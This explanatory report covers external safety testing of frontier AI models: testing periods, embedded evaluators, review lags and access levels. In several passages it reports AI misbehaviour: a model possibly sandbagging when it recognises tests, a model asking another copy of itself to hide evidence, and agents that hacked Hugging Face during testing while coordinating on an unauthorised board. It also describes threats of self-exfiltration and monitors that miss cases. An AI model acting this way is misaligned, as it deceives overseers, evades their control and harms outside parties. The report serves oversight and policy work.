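The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The older tasks, which a program can score, could not have revealed either weakness, however long METR had run them.

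#### Models that recognise tests

Running a test more times doesn't help much if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises that it is being tested. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily have recognised its tasks as tests, and so could have underperformed on purpose. METR looked for signs of this in 81 records of the model's reasoning and found none. This is limited reassurance, because the sample was small and the automated monitor METR used for many of the records had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier check.

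With more time, METR could have read more of the model's written reasoning, and it said it hoped to cover all its main runs in future. Reading the reasoning helps only if it shows what the model is doing. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of cases in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. A later model that misbehaved less could be safer, or it could have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot determine which, because the tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

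## Testing that does not wait for a release

A model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it, so a test timed to the public release may come too late. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they can study models earlier and for longer. This helps evaluators find problems sooner, but their findings aren't always published quickly. METR published two reviews of the risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, one 97 days after that date and the other 113 days after.

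### Harm before release

METR argued in January 2025 that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest, instead of concentrating on release. Crash tests before a car goes on sale make sense because the main danger is to the people who use it, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public as soon as it exists. Someone could steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), employees could misuse it in secret, or the model could pursue goals of its own by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. A test just before release comes after all of these risks have begun.

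In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that month that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported. He expected a smart, misaligned model to do damage during training or internal tests.

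Testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point and adds that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But testers can't learn how a company supervises a model by testing the model alone.

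The incident also shows that earlier testing is not enough. The break-in happened during a test, so an outsider running the same test a month earlier might have set off the same attack then. Testers also need an environment that the model can't escape, and former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that it is hard to build one for something much smarter than the environment's builders.

### Why release is still a useful checkpoint

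METR called testing before release likely necessary and did not want developers to stop it. Release opens a model to people the developer has never vetted, including some who want help with cybercrime or weapons.

A company can end the risk from customers' or its own staff's use of a model by withdrawing their access. Training is harder to undo, because thieves could still take the stored weights. METR used this difference to argue for stronger safeguards early in development. For open-weight models, though, the same reasoning makes release the most important checkpoint, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

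OpenAI deliberately trained dangerous versions of its open-weight model gpt-oss to estimate what a malicious user could do with it. Before the release, outside experts spent several weeks reviewing the method, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response.

Tying tests to release also has a practical advantage, because outsiders can see when a release happens. They would struggle to check a rule requiring tests before internal deployment, since companies rarely publish that date. A developer can also review a model at more than one stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release, and the company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

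### The dates for Claude Mythos Preview

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. Anthropic opened the model to selected users on 7 April, and METR published the model's time horizon on 8 May. The intervals from testing to release and from testing to publication are given as ranges because this report has no exact date for the March test.

| From | To | Days |
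|---|---|---|
| METR's test | Limited release | 7–37 |
| Limited release | METR's published result | 31 |
| METR's test | METR's published result | 38–68 |

The usual measure of publication lag leaves out the time between the test and the limited release. Internal use could make the full interval longer. If Anthropic's staff were already using the model on 1 March, for example, they had it at least 37 days before any customer did and at least 68 days before the public saw METR's result.

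METR collected its evidence before the first customers got the model, so late access doesn't explain why those customers had to wait a month for the result. METR may have needed some of that time to interpret the evidence, because the model was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Its solution is to show evaluators the information and let them publish their conclusions.

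Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has more commercial reason than METR to stay on good terms with developers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

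| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control during training, testing or internal use, and whether anyone would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error), with a second project on monitoring planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
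| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is about ten times as long as it had with Claude Opus 4.6, which was at most 12 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, so at that pace Apollo would be there for at least one major release. It could follow a model through several stages of development instead of first seeing it in the last two weeks before release.

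Transluce's embedded assessment pilot with OpenAI runs for six weeks, starting in early December. The nonprofit says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A request that takes a week to settle would last a sixth of the pilot, although Transluce can work on other things while it waits. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and plans to publish which requests the company refused.

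Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Talking to staff matters because it reveals what an evaluator has failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

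Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise, but he credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work could make the models safer without telling the public much, although it also plans to publish some findings.

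### Risk reports on a schedule

A periodic risk report describes the risks from all of a developer's models on a given date, including models it has not released. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers risks as of 15 July, when only the company's own staff could use its most capable model. A system card would not have covered that model until its release.

Outside evaluators can review such a report or write their own. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of what the companies release.

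Without a release, the delay needs a different starting point:

review lag = date of publication − date of the report or situation under review

| METR's assessment | Starting date | Published | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report | Summer 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | At least 36 |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 Feb 2026 | 12 Mar 2026 | 29 |
| Anthropic's February report, automated research | 24 Feb 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 73 |
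| Frontier Risk Report | 16 Feb to 16 Mar 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 64–92 |
| Anthropic's August report, misalignment | 15 Jul 2026 | 20 Oct 2026 | 97 |
| Anthropic's August report, automated research | 15 Jul 2026 | 5 Nov 2026 | 113 |
| AI research at Anthropic | October 2026 | 5 Nov 2026 | 5–35 |

The lags don't establish a trend because they are counted from different kinds of dates. The count starts from the report's own date for the Opus 4.6 and February reports, but from the date the report describes for the August report. Anthropic published the August report sometime that month, so METR's reviews came 50 to 80 days and 66 to 96 days after publication.

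The choice of date matters even more for the pilot. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) appeared on the same day as METR's review. The lag is zero if measured from the report's release, but readers had waited at least five weeks since the end of the summer it describes.

METR can review a single document quickly. Its review of the Opus 4.6 report covered the version of 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March, nine days before publication (METR, 2026).

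Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 by the time METR's first review of the August report appeared on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk from misalignment in July had been low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reasoning becomes less reliable with each stronger model.

In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, the public learned of the possibility almost four months later.

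METR published its assessment of October on the same day as this review, no more than 35 days after the situation the assessment describes. METR had extensive access to unpublished information for both. The October assessment is the best evidence so far that close access can give the public more recent conclusions, but it is a single case.

#### Outside auditors

More outside checks are due under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

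Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any US state.

An annual audit can leave the public with information more than a year old. Suppose each audit describes a company on 1 January and takes 97 days to publish, as METR's review of misalignment did. Just before the next audit appears, the latest one describes the company as it was 462 days earlier (365 + 97). If each leader on Epoch AI's index lasted the usual seven weeks, the lead would change about nine times in that period. Annual audits are better suited to things that change more slowly, such as whether a company has working monitors and follows its own safety rules.

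### Who can hold back the findings

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to redact certain sensitive material. METR can disclose that Anthropic required redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information. This stops a company from quietly removing the basis for a conclusion. METR used its right to disclose this in its October assessment, which was heavily redacted.

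METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of its February report, and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

OpenAI's contract terms from 2025 were stricter than the new arrangements. Testers needed written approval to publish, and results from unreleased models counted as confidential. OpenAI can now redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication, but Apollo says OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

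OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about a model's character, such as a tendency to deceive, because publishing it helps attackers less and users may need the warning.

Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

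Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. It will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If a model never reaches customers, the public could wait indefinitely for results about it, even though the argument for earlier testing is about such models.

Findings can improve safety before they are published. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents. Their report appeared on 22 October and describes the system as it stood on 21 July, 93 days earlier. When the researchers began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs. By the end of October, it was monitoring every run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

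Continuous access probably shortens the delay for evaluators and developers, but for the public, some of the delay seems to have moved from testing to publication. The public got METR's conclusions on GPT-5 six days after OpenAI received the preliminary results, but METR's view of Claude Mythos 5.2 was 47 days old when it was published. Two cases can't prove a general shift, but one is plausible because METR's findings on both models came out on the day of the announcement, and the earlier an evaluator starts, the longer the gap between a finding and that day.

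## Proposed minimum testing periods and their costs

Two published standards give 20 business days as the usual minimum for testing a frontier model, but almost none of the recorded testing periods are that long. The number seems to be based on expert judgement, although it is consistent with how long testers have said their work takes. Longer testing burdens a developer most when it starts late, so starting earlier would avoid much of the burden.

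### The numbers on offer

Companies that sign the European code agree to give both their own testers and outside ones enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a minimum, not a fixed requirement, and calls it "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary, which makes the phrase stronger than it would be in ordinary use. The text, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

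AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists the standard's first version as updated on 4 December 2025. According to miclchen, AEF-1 states that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" for the various stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems". This estimate does not cover routine updates, and "often" allows for exceptions even among novel systems.

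The testing periods debated in Washington applied to government testing of models that are good at hacking. They are in calendar days, so the table converts all periods to weekdays.

| Proposal | Period | Weekdays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code | At least 20 business days | 20 | Voluntary to sign, but a way to comply with EU law |
| AEF-1 | Often at least 20 business days | 20 | Voluntary standard |
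| Some in the US industry | 14 days | 10 | Not adopted |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | 20–22 | Voluntary |
| Earlier draft of the order | Up to 90 days | 64–65 | Never signed |

The two standards set minimums, while the American order sets a maximum. A developer that allowed 30 days would satisfy all three, and one that allowed five would still comply with the American order.

Only the European figure is connected to binding law. The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most advanced models, and a company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the 20-day example. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, so they have to show compliance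 with the Act another way.

The Commission could not request information, demand access to models or recall them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but GPT-5 was released five days after that cutoff and does not get the extension.

A signatory that gives an outside tester two weeks has not necessarily broken the code. It could argue that the method was well established or that the risk needed less time to test. It could also go without outside testers if it searched early and found nobody qualified, as long as it accounted for the extra uncertainty. The code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days.

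### What the numbers rest on

The code gives no calculation for its 20-day figure. AEF-1 has the same figure, but its current version is dated almost five months after the code and may have taken the number from it, so their agreement is weak evidence that 20 days is right.

Charnock and colleagues make the fullest argument for the figure in their paper on external access. They write that testers with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They base this on earlier papers, companies' reports and discussions with experts. Giving similar teams the same model for one, two and four weeks and comparing what they found would provide better evidence, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

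METR's usual evaluation takes one to two weeks, so METR could repeat it once within 20 business days, which gives the proposed minimum some independent support. Epoch AI's run on MirrorCode took 19 days, which would not leave enough time for a second attempt. Twenty business days is therefore generous for existing tests with short tasks but too short for some of the newest tests.

The Washington figures are supported by even less evidence. The lobbying firm BGR's account of the drop from 90 days to 30 describes political and industry pressure but includes no estimate of how long the tests take.

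### How many recorded periods are long enough

Thirteen disclosed periods of private testing are precise enough to compare with the standard. The table lists the eight longest.

| Model | Tester | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | 16 to preliminary results, 20 to release |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | About 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 |
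| o1-mini | METR | 8–10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | At most 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 6 |

The other five periods, for o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and three Claude models, lasted about a week each. Therefore, at most one of the 13 periods, METR's testing of GPT-5, reached 20 business days, and only if METR kept its access until release day. The disclosed periods of government testing before release also lasted about a week.

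Testing periods look longer when counted in calendar days instead of business days. METR had three weeks with o3, which seems to meet a 20-day standard because it is 21 calendar days, but it is only 15 business days.

The longest periods that Google and xAI reported to the Future of Life Institute come to 15 to 25 business days for Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than 25 for Grok 4. The Grok 4 period would clearly meet the standard. Charnock and colleagues write that no frontier company appears to have given outside testers more than 20 business days. xAI's answer contradicts this, but outsiders cannot check whether it is accurate.

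Almost all of these tests took place before the Commission could enforce anything. The exceptions are METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Ten business days is half the period the code gives as an example, though other testers may have had longer, since their testing periods are not public.

### Time works together with access

How much a tester learns in 20 days also depends on what the developer lets it do. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, which they believe match the code's three standards for appropriate practice.

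| Level | What testers can do with the model | Information | Business days | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including a version without safety training, and read its reasoning | Mostly basic | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also train it on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | More detail on settings and the developer's tests | At least 20 | Significant jumps in ability |
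| AL3 | Also examine and change its internal workings | Full internal reports and details of the training data | More than 20 | Step changes in ability |

AL1 is supposed to correspond to "best practice", which the code defines as what developers accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks. Few developers are known to have given anyone 20 business days, so the testing period at even this lowest level is a goal rather than normal practice. AL1 is also stricter than AEF-1, which applies the 20-day period to substantially new systems but not to minor updates. Charnock and colleagues overstate the code in one passage, writing that it "requires" 20 business days for most evaluations, but they describe the wording correctly elsewhere in the paper.

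METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol covers much of AL1's model access, but outsiders cannot tell whether the test reached AL1 overall because the dates were not published.

#### How a shorter test can find more

Suppose a model can do 70 of 100 dangerous tasks, and its safeguards block 60 of the 100, spread evenly over the tasks it can and cannot do. One tester has the ordinary version for 20 working days. The tester spends five days on setup and running all the tasks, then 15 days getting around the safeguards, which takes half a day per task. Another tester has a version without safeguards for five days.

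| | Ordinary version, 20 days | No safeguards, 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks not blocked | 40 | 100 |
| Tasks unblocked by hand | 30 | – |
| Tasks the model completes | 49 | 70 |

The first tester works four times as long as the second but underestimates the model's ability by about a third. It would need another 15 days to unblock the remaining tasks. However, its result provides evidence about how well the safeguards work, which the second tester's result does not.

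Deeper access can also greatly reduce the number of attempts a tester needs. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only read its output needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer. A tester who can see the model's probabilities could measure the chance of that exact answer directly. This works less well if the same dangerous content could be worded in many ways.

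Charnock and colleagues suggest that richer access or information can partly make up for a short test. But they warn that access, information and time are not substitutes for one another, because testers need time to use what they get. If a developer hands over hundreds of pages of internal results on the first day of a five-day test, the testers will hardly be able to read them.

Apollo Research's attempt to test Claude Opus 4.6 supports both points. Even with deeper access, Apollo would still have needed to design new experiments. But if it could have suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, as Anthropic did, it might have learned something useful in the 12 days it had. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried such methods on a closed model. Goodfire's later work inside OpenAI may change that.

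### What a longer wait costs

Developers' first argument against a minimum testing period is that people go without a useful model while others test it. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that in the first month with Claude Mythos Preview, about 50 of Anthropic's partners used the model to flag more than 10,000 serious flaws that nobody had known about. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Another 20 business days of testing before the partners got access would have delayed nearly all of this work by a month, and attackers could have found some of the flaws in the meantime.

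This is a strong argument for giving defenders early access, but a weaker one for releasing a model to everyone, because attackers would then have had the same tool.

Waiting can also put a company behind its competitors. Apollo's first full working day with Claude Opus 4.6 was 26 January 2026, so a testing period of 20 business days would have ended on 20 February. Anthropic could have released the model on 23 February at the earliest, 18 days later than it did, and even that would have left no time to act on the findings. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February. Waiting would have put Anthropic's release four days after Google's instead of two weeks before it. A company that waits alone may also not make anyone safer if its customers use a rival's less tested model instead.

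Requiring every company to wait removes much of this disadvantage. The public still gets each model later, and a company can still gain by testing less than it should if nobody can see how long its testers had.

The cost also depends heavily on when testing starts. For a developer that waits for the results:

added delay = time for testing + time to act on findings − time the developer would have taken anyway

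METR had tested GPT-5 for 16 weekdays when it gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. Four more weekdays of testing would have moved those results to 7 August. If OpenAI had still taken six days to respond, the release would have moved from 7 August to 13 August. The same standard would have delayed GPT-5 by six days and Opus 4.6 by at least 18, mainly because METR got GPT-5 four weeks before release and Apollo got Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before.

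Launches that reach Europe later than America are a poor guide to the effects of testing before release. OpenAI opened Deep Research to European Pro subscribers three days after the first users got it. Comparing the two groups could show what Europeans lost by waiting, but not how long safety testing takes, because regional delays have other possible causes, such as privacy rules. The model was also already in public use elsewhere, so a regional delay doesn't prevent the harms that testing before release is meant to catch.

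#### Secrets, staff and changing models

Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by outside testers unlikely but serious. They say that someone who can see a model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and that a tester working for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. A record of which attacks got past the safeguards would also be valuable to criminals.

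This risk depends more on how deep the access is than on how long it lasts. Limiting a test to one week, for example, would do little about a tester who copied something on the first day. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, matches kinds of access with security risks and controls, and proposes common access tiers. Developers can use accounts that expire, keep the model on their own servers and log what testers do.

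Testing also takes up the developer's staff time. If each outside group needed one engineer full-time for 20 business days, four groups would use 80 days of engineers' time per release. These engineers would often be the busiest staff just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single contact person for all testers and standard terms to avoid new negotiations for each test.

The model may also change during the test, as happened with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and a longer test gives the developer more opportunities to change it. Freezing the model for the whole period would prevent this, but it would also stop the developer from fixing problems as testers report them.

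Developers also doubt that every model needs the same treatment. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts", as a complement to the companies' own safety work, and calls for evaluation science and best practice to advance alongside longer-term standards. This is a reasonable objection to setting a fixed testing period while the methods are still changing, but it leaves developers to decide which contexts are appropriate.

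### Testing for longer without releasing later

Testers can do most of their work on an early checkpoint and confirm the results on the final one. If they spend 15 of their 20 business days on the early version, only the last five have to come after the developer finishes the model.

The confirmation needs enough runs to detect a difference between the checkpoints. Suppose a model succeeds in about half of its runs. With 50 runs on each checkpoint, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points, so testers might miss a 15-point improvement in the final version. With 400 runs on each, the margin falls to about seven points. Five days is enough for that many runs if the tasks are short, but not if each run lasts several days.

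Preparing tests in advance also saves time, as UK AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 suggest. Developers can prepare too. Before METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max began, OpenAI could have written many of the answers that METR waited five days for. Preparation helps least with the most important models to test, those with new kinds of abilities, because they may need tests that nobody could have written earlier.

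A staged release lets some users have a model while testing continues. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to approved partners, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. Most of the benefits that R&D World describes came during such a stage, as did METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview.

For open-weight models, the first stage can be a version that runs only on the developer's computers. The 11 days that Moonshot allowed for Kimi K3 were enough for a narrow government test of the model's hacking ability, but left little time for action afterwards.

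Staging works only if the stages differ substantially. Deep Research's did not, because its first stage was open to any Pro subscriber. Staging also does not address the risks of internal use.

#### Matching the time to the model

It makes sense to spend less time on a minor update than on a major advance, and the code allows this. A developer needs no outside testers for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, the new model must pass three checks against an older reference model:

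- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

This approach could let a company make a long series of small improvements without ever running a full test. The code partly prevents this by requiring that the reference model either went through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. A later model that skipped the full assessment therefore can't serve as the reference for the next one.

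Quick benchmarks can also fail to flag a new kind of model. METR found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, performed no better than the best public model METR had tested, so screening based on those scores could have justified a short test. A safer rule would require the full 20 business days for any model that scores clearly higher than its predecessor, or that uses a new training method or new tools.

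Someone also has to do the screening, and a developer under pressure to release has a reason to call its model a minor update. An outside group could make such a claim easier to check by running benchmarks within a day or two and publishing the scores.

#### A right to report that time was too short

If testers have the right to say publicly that they had too little time, developers have a reason to give them more. Using this right does not delay a release. Without it, publication can depend on the developer, as it did for Apollo's statement on Claude Opus 4.6.

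The right may be hard to use even when a contract guarantees it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that taking part in an evaluation doesn't give a tester authority over it. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three international joint tests. In the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access behind them had at most partial independence. They also cite earlier research showing that people who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even when nobody censors them.

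Private testers of frontier models also depend on developers for access to the next model, which can make it hard to complain about too little testing time. Complaining would be easier if testers gave the start and end dates of their access in every report and answered a standard question about whether the time was sufficient, because publishing the dates would then be routine and wouldn't seem like an accusation.

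In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend settling access rights before the work begins, so that a developer can't restrict access midway or block a follow-up on a worrying result. For a fixed-length test, those rights could include an automatic extension when the developer replaces the checkpoint or finds a bug.

### Conditions for an adequate period

No single number of days suits every test. An outsider could check whether a particular period was adequate from a short list of facts, provided that the tester or developer published them:

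1. The report gives the first and last day of access and the number of business days between them. If there were fewer than 20, it explains why fewer were enough for this model and these tests.
2. The time available for running the tests was at least twice as long as the longest run, so that the tester could repeat it after a fault.
3. The tester had the final checkpoint for part of the period and reports how its results compared with those from earlier versions.
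4. For tests of dangerous abilities, the tester could use a version without safeguards and read the model's reasoning.
5. Usage limits were high enough to finish all the planned runs, including repeats.
6. The developer answered the tester's critical questions before the main runs began, or extended the period by the length of the wait.
7. The developer received the findings before it decided to release the model, and the report gives the number of days it had to act on them.
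8. If the developer changed the model or repaired a safeguard in response, the tester could test it again.
9. The tester could publish all of these facts, and its own view of whether the time was sufficient, without the developer's approval.
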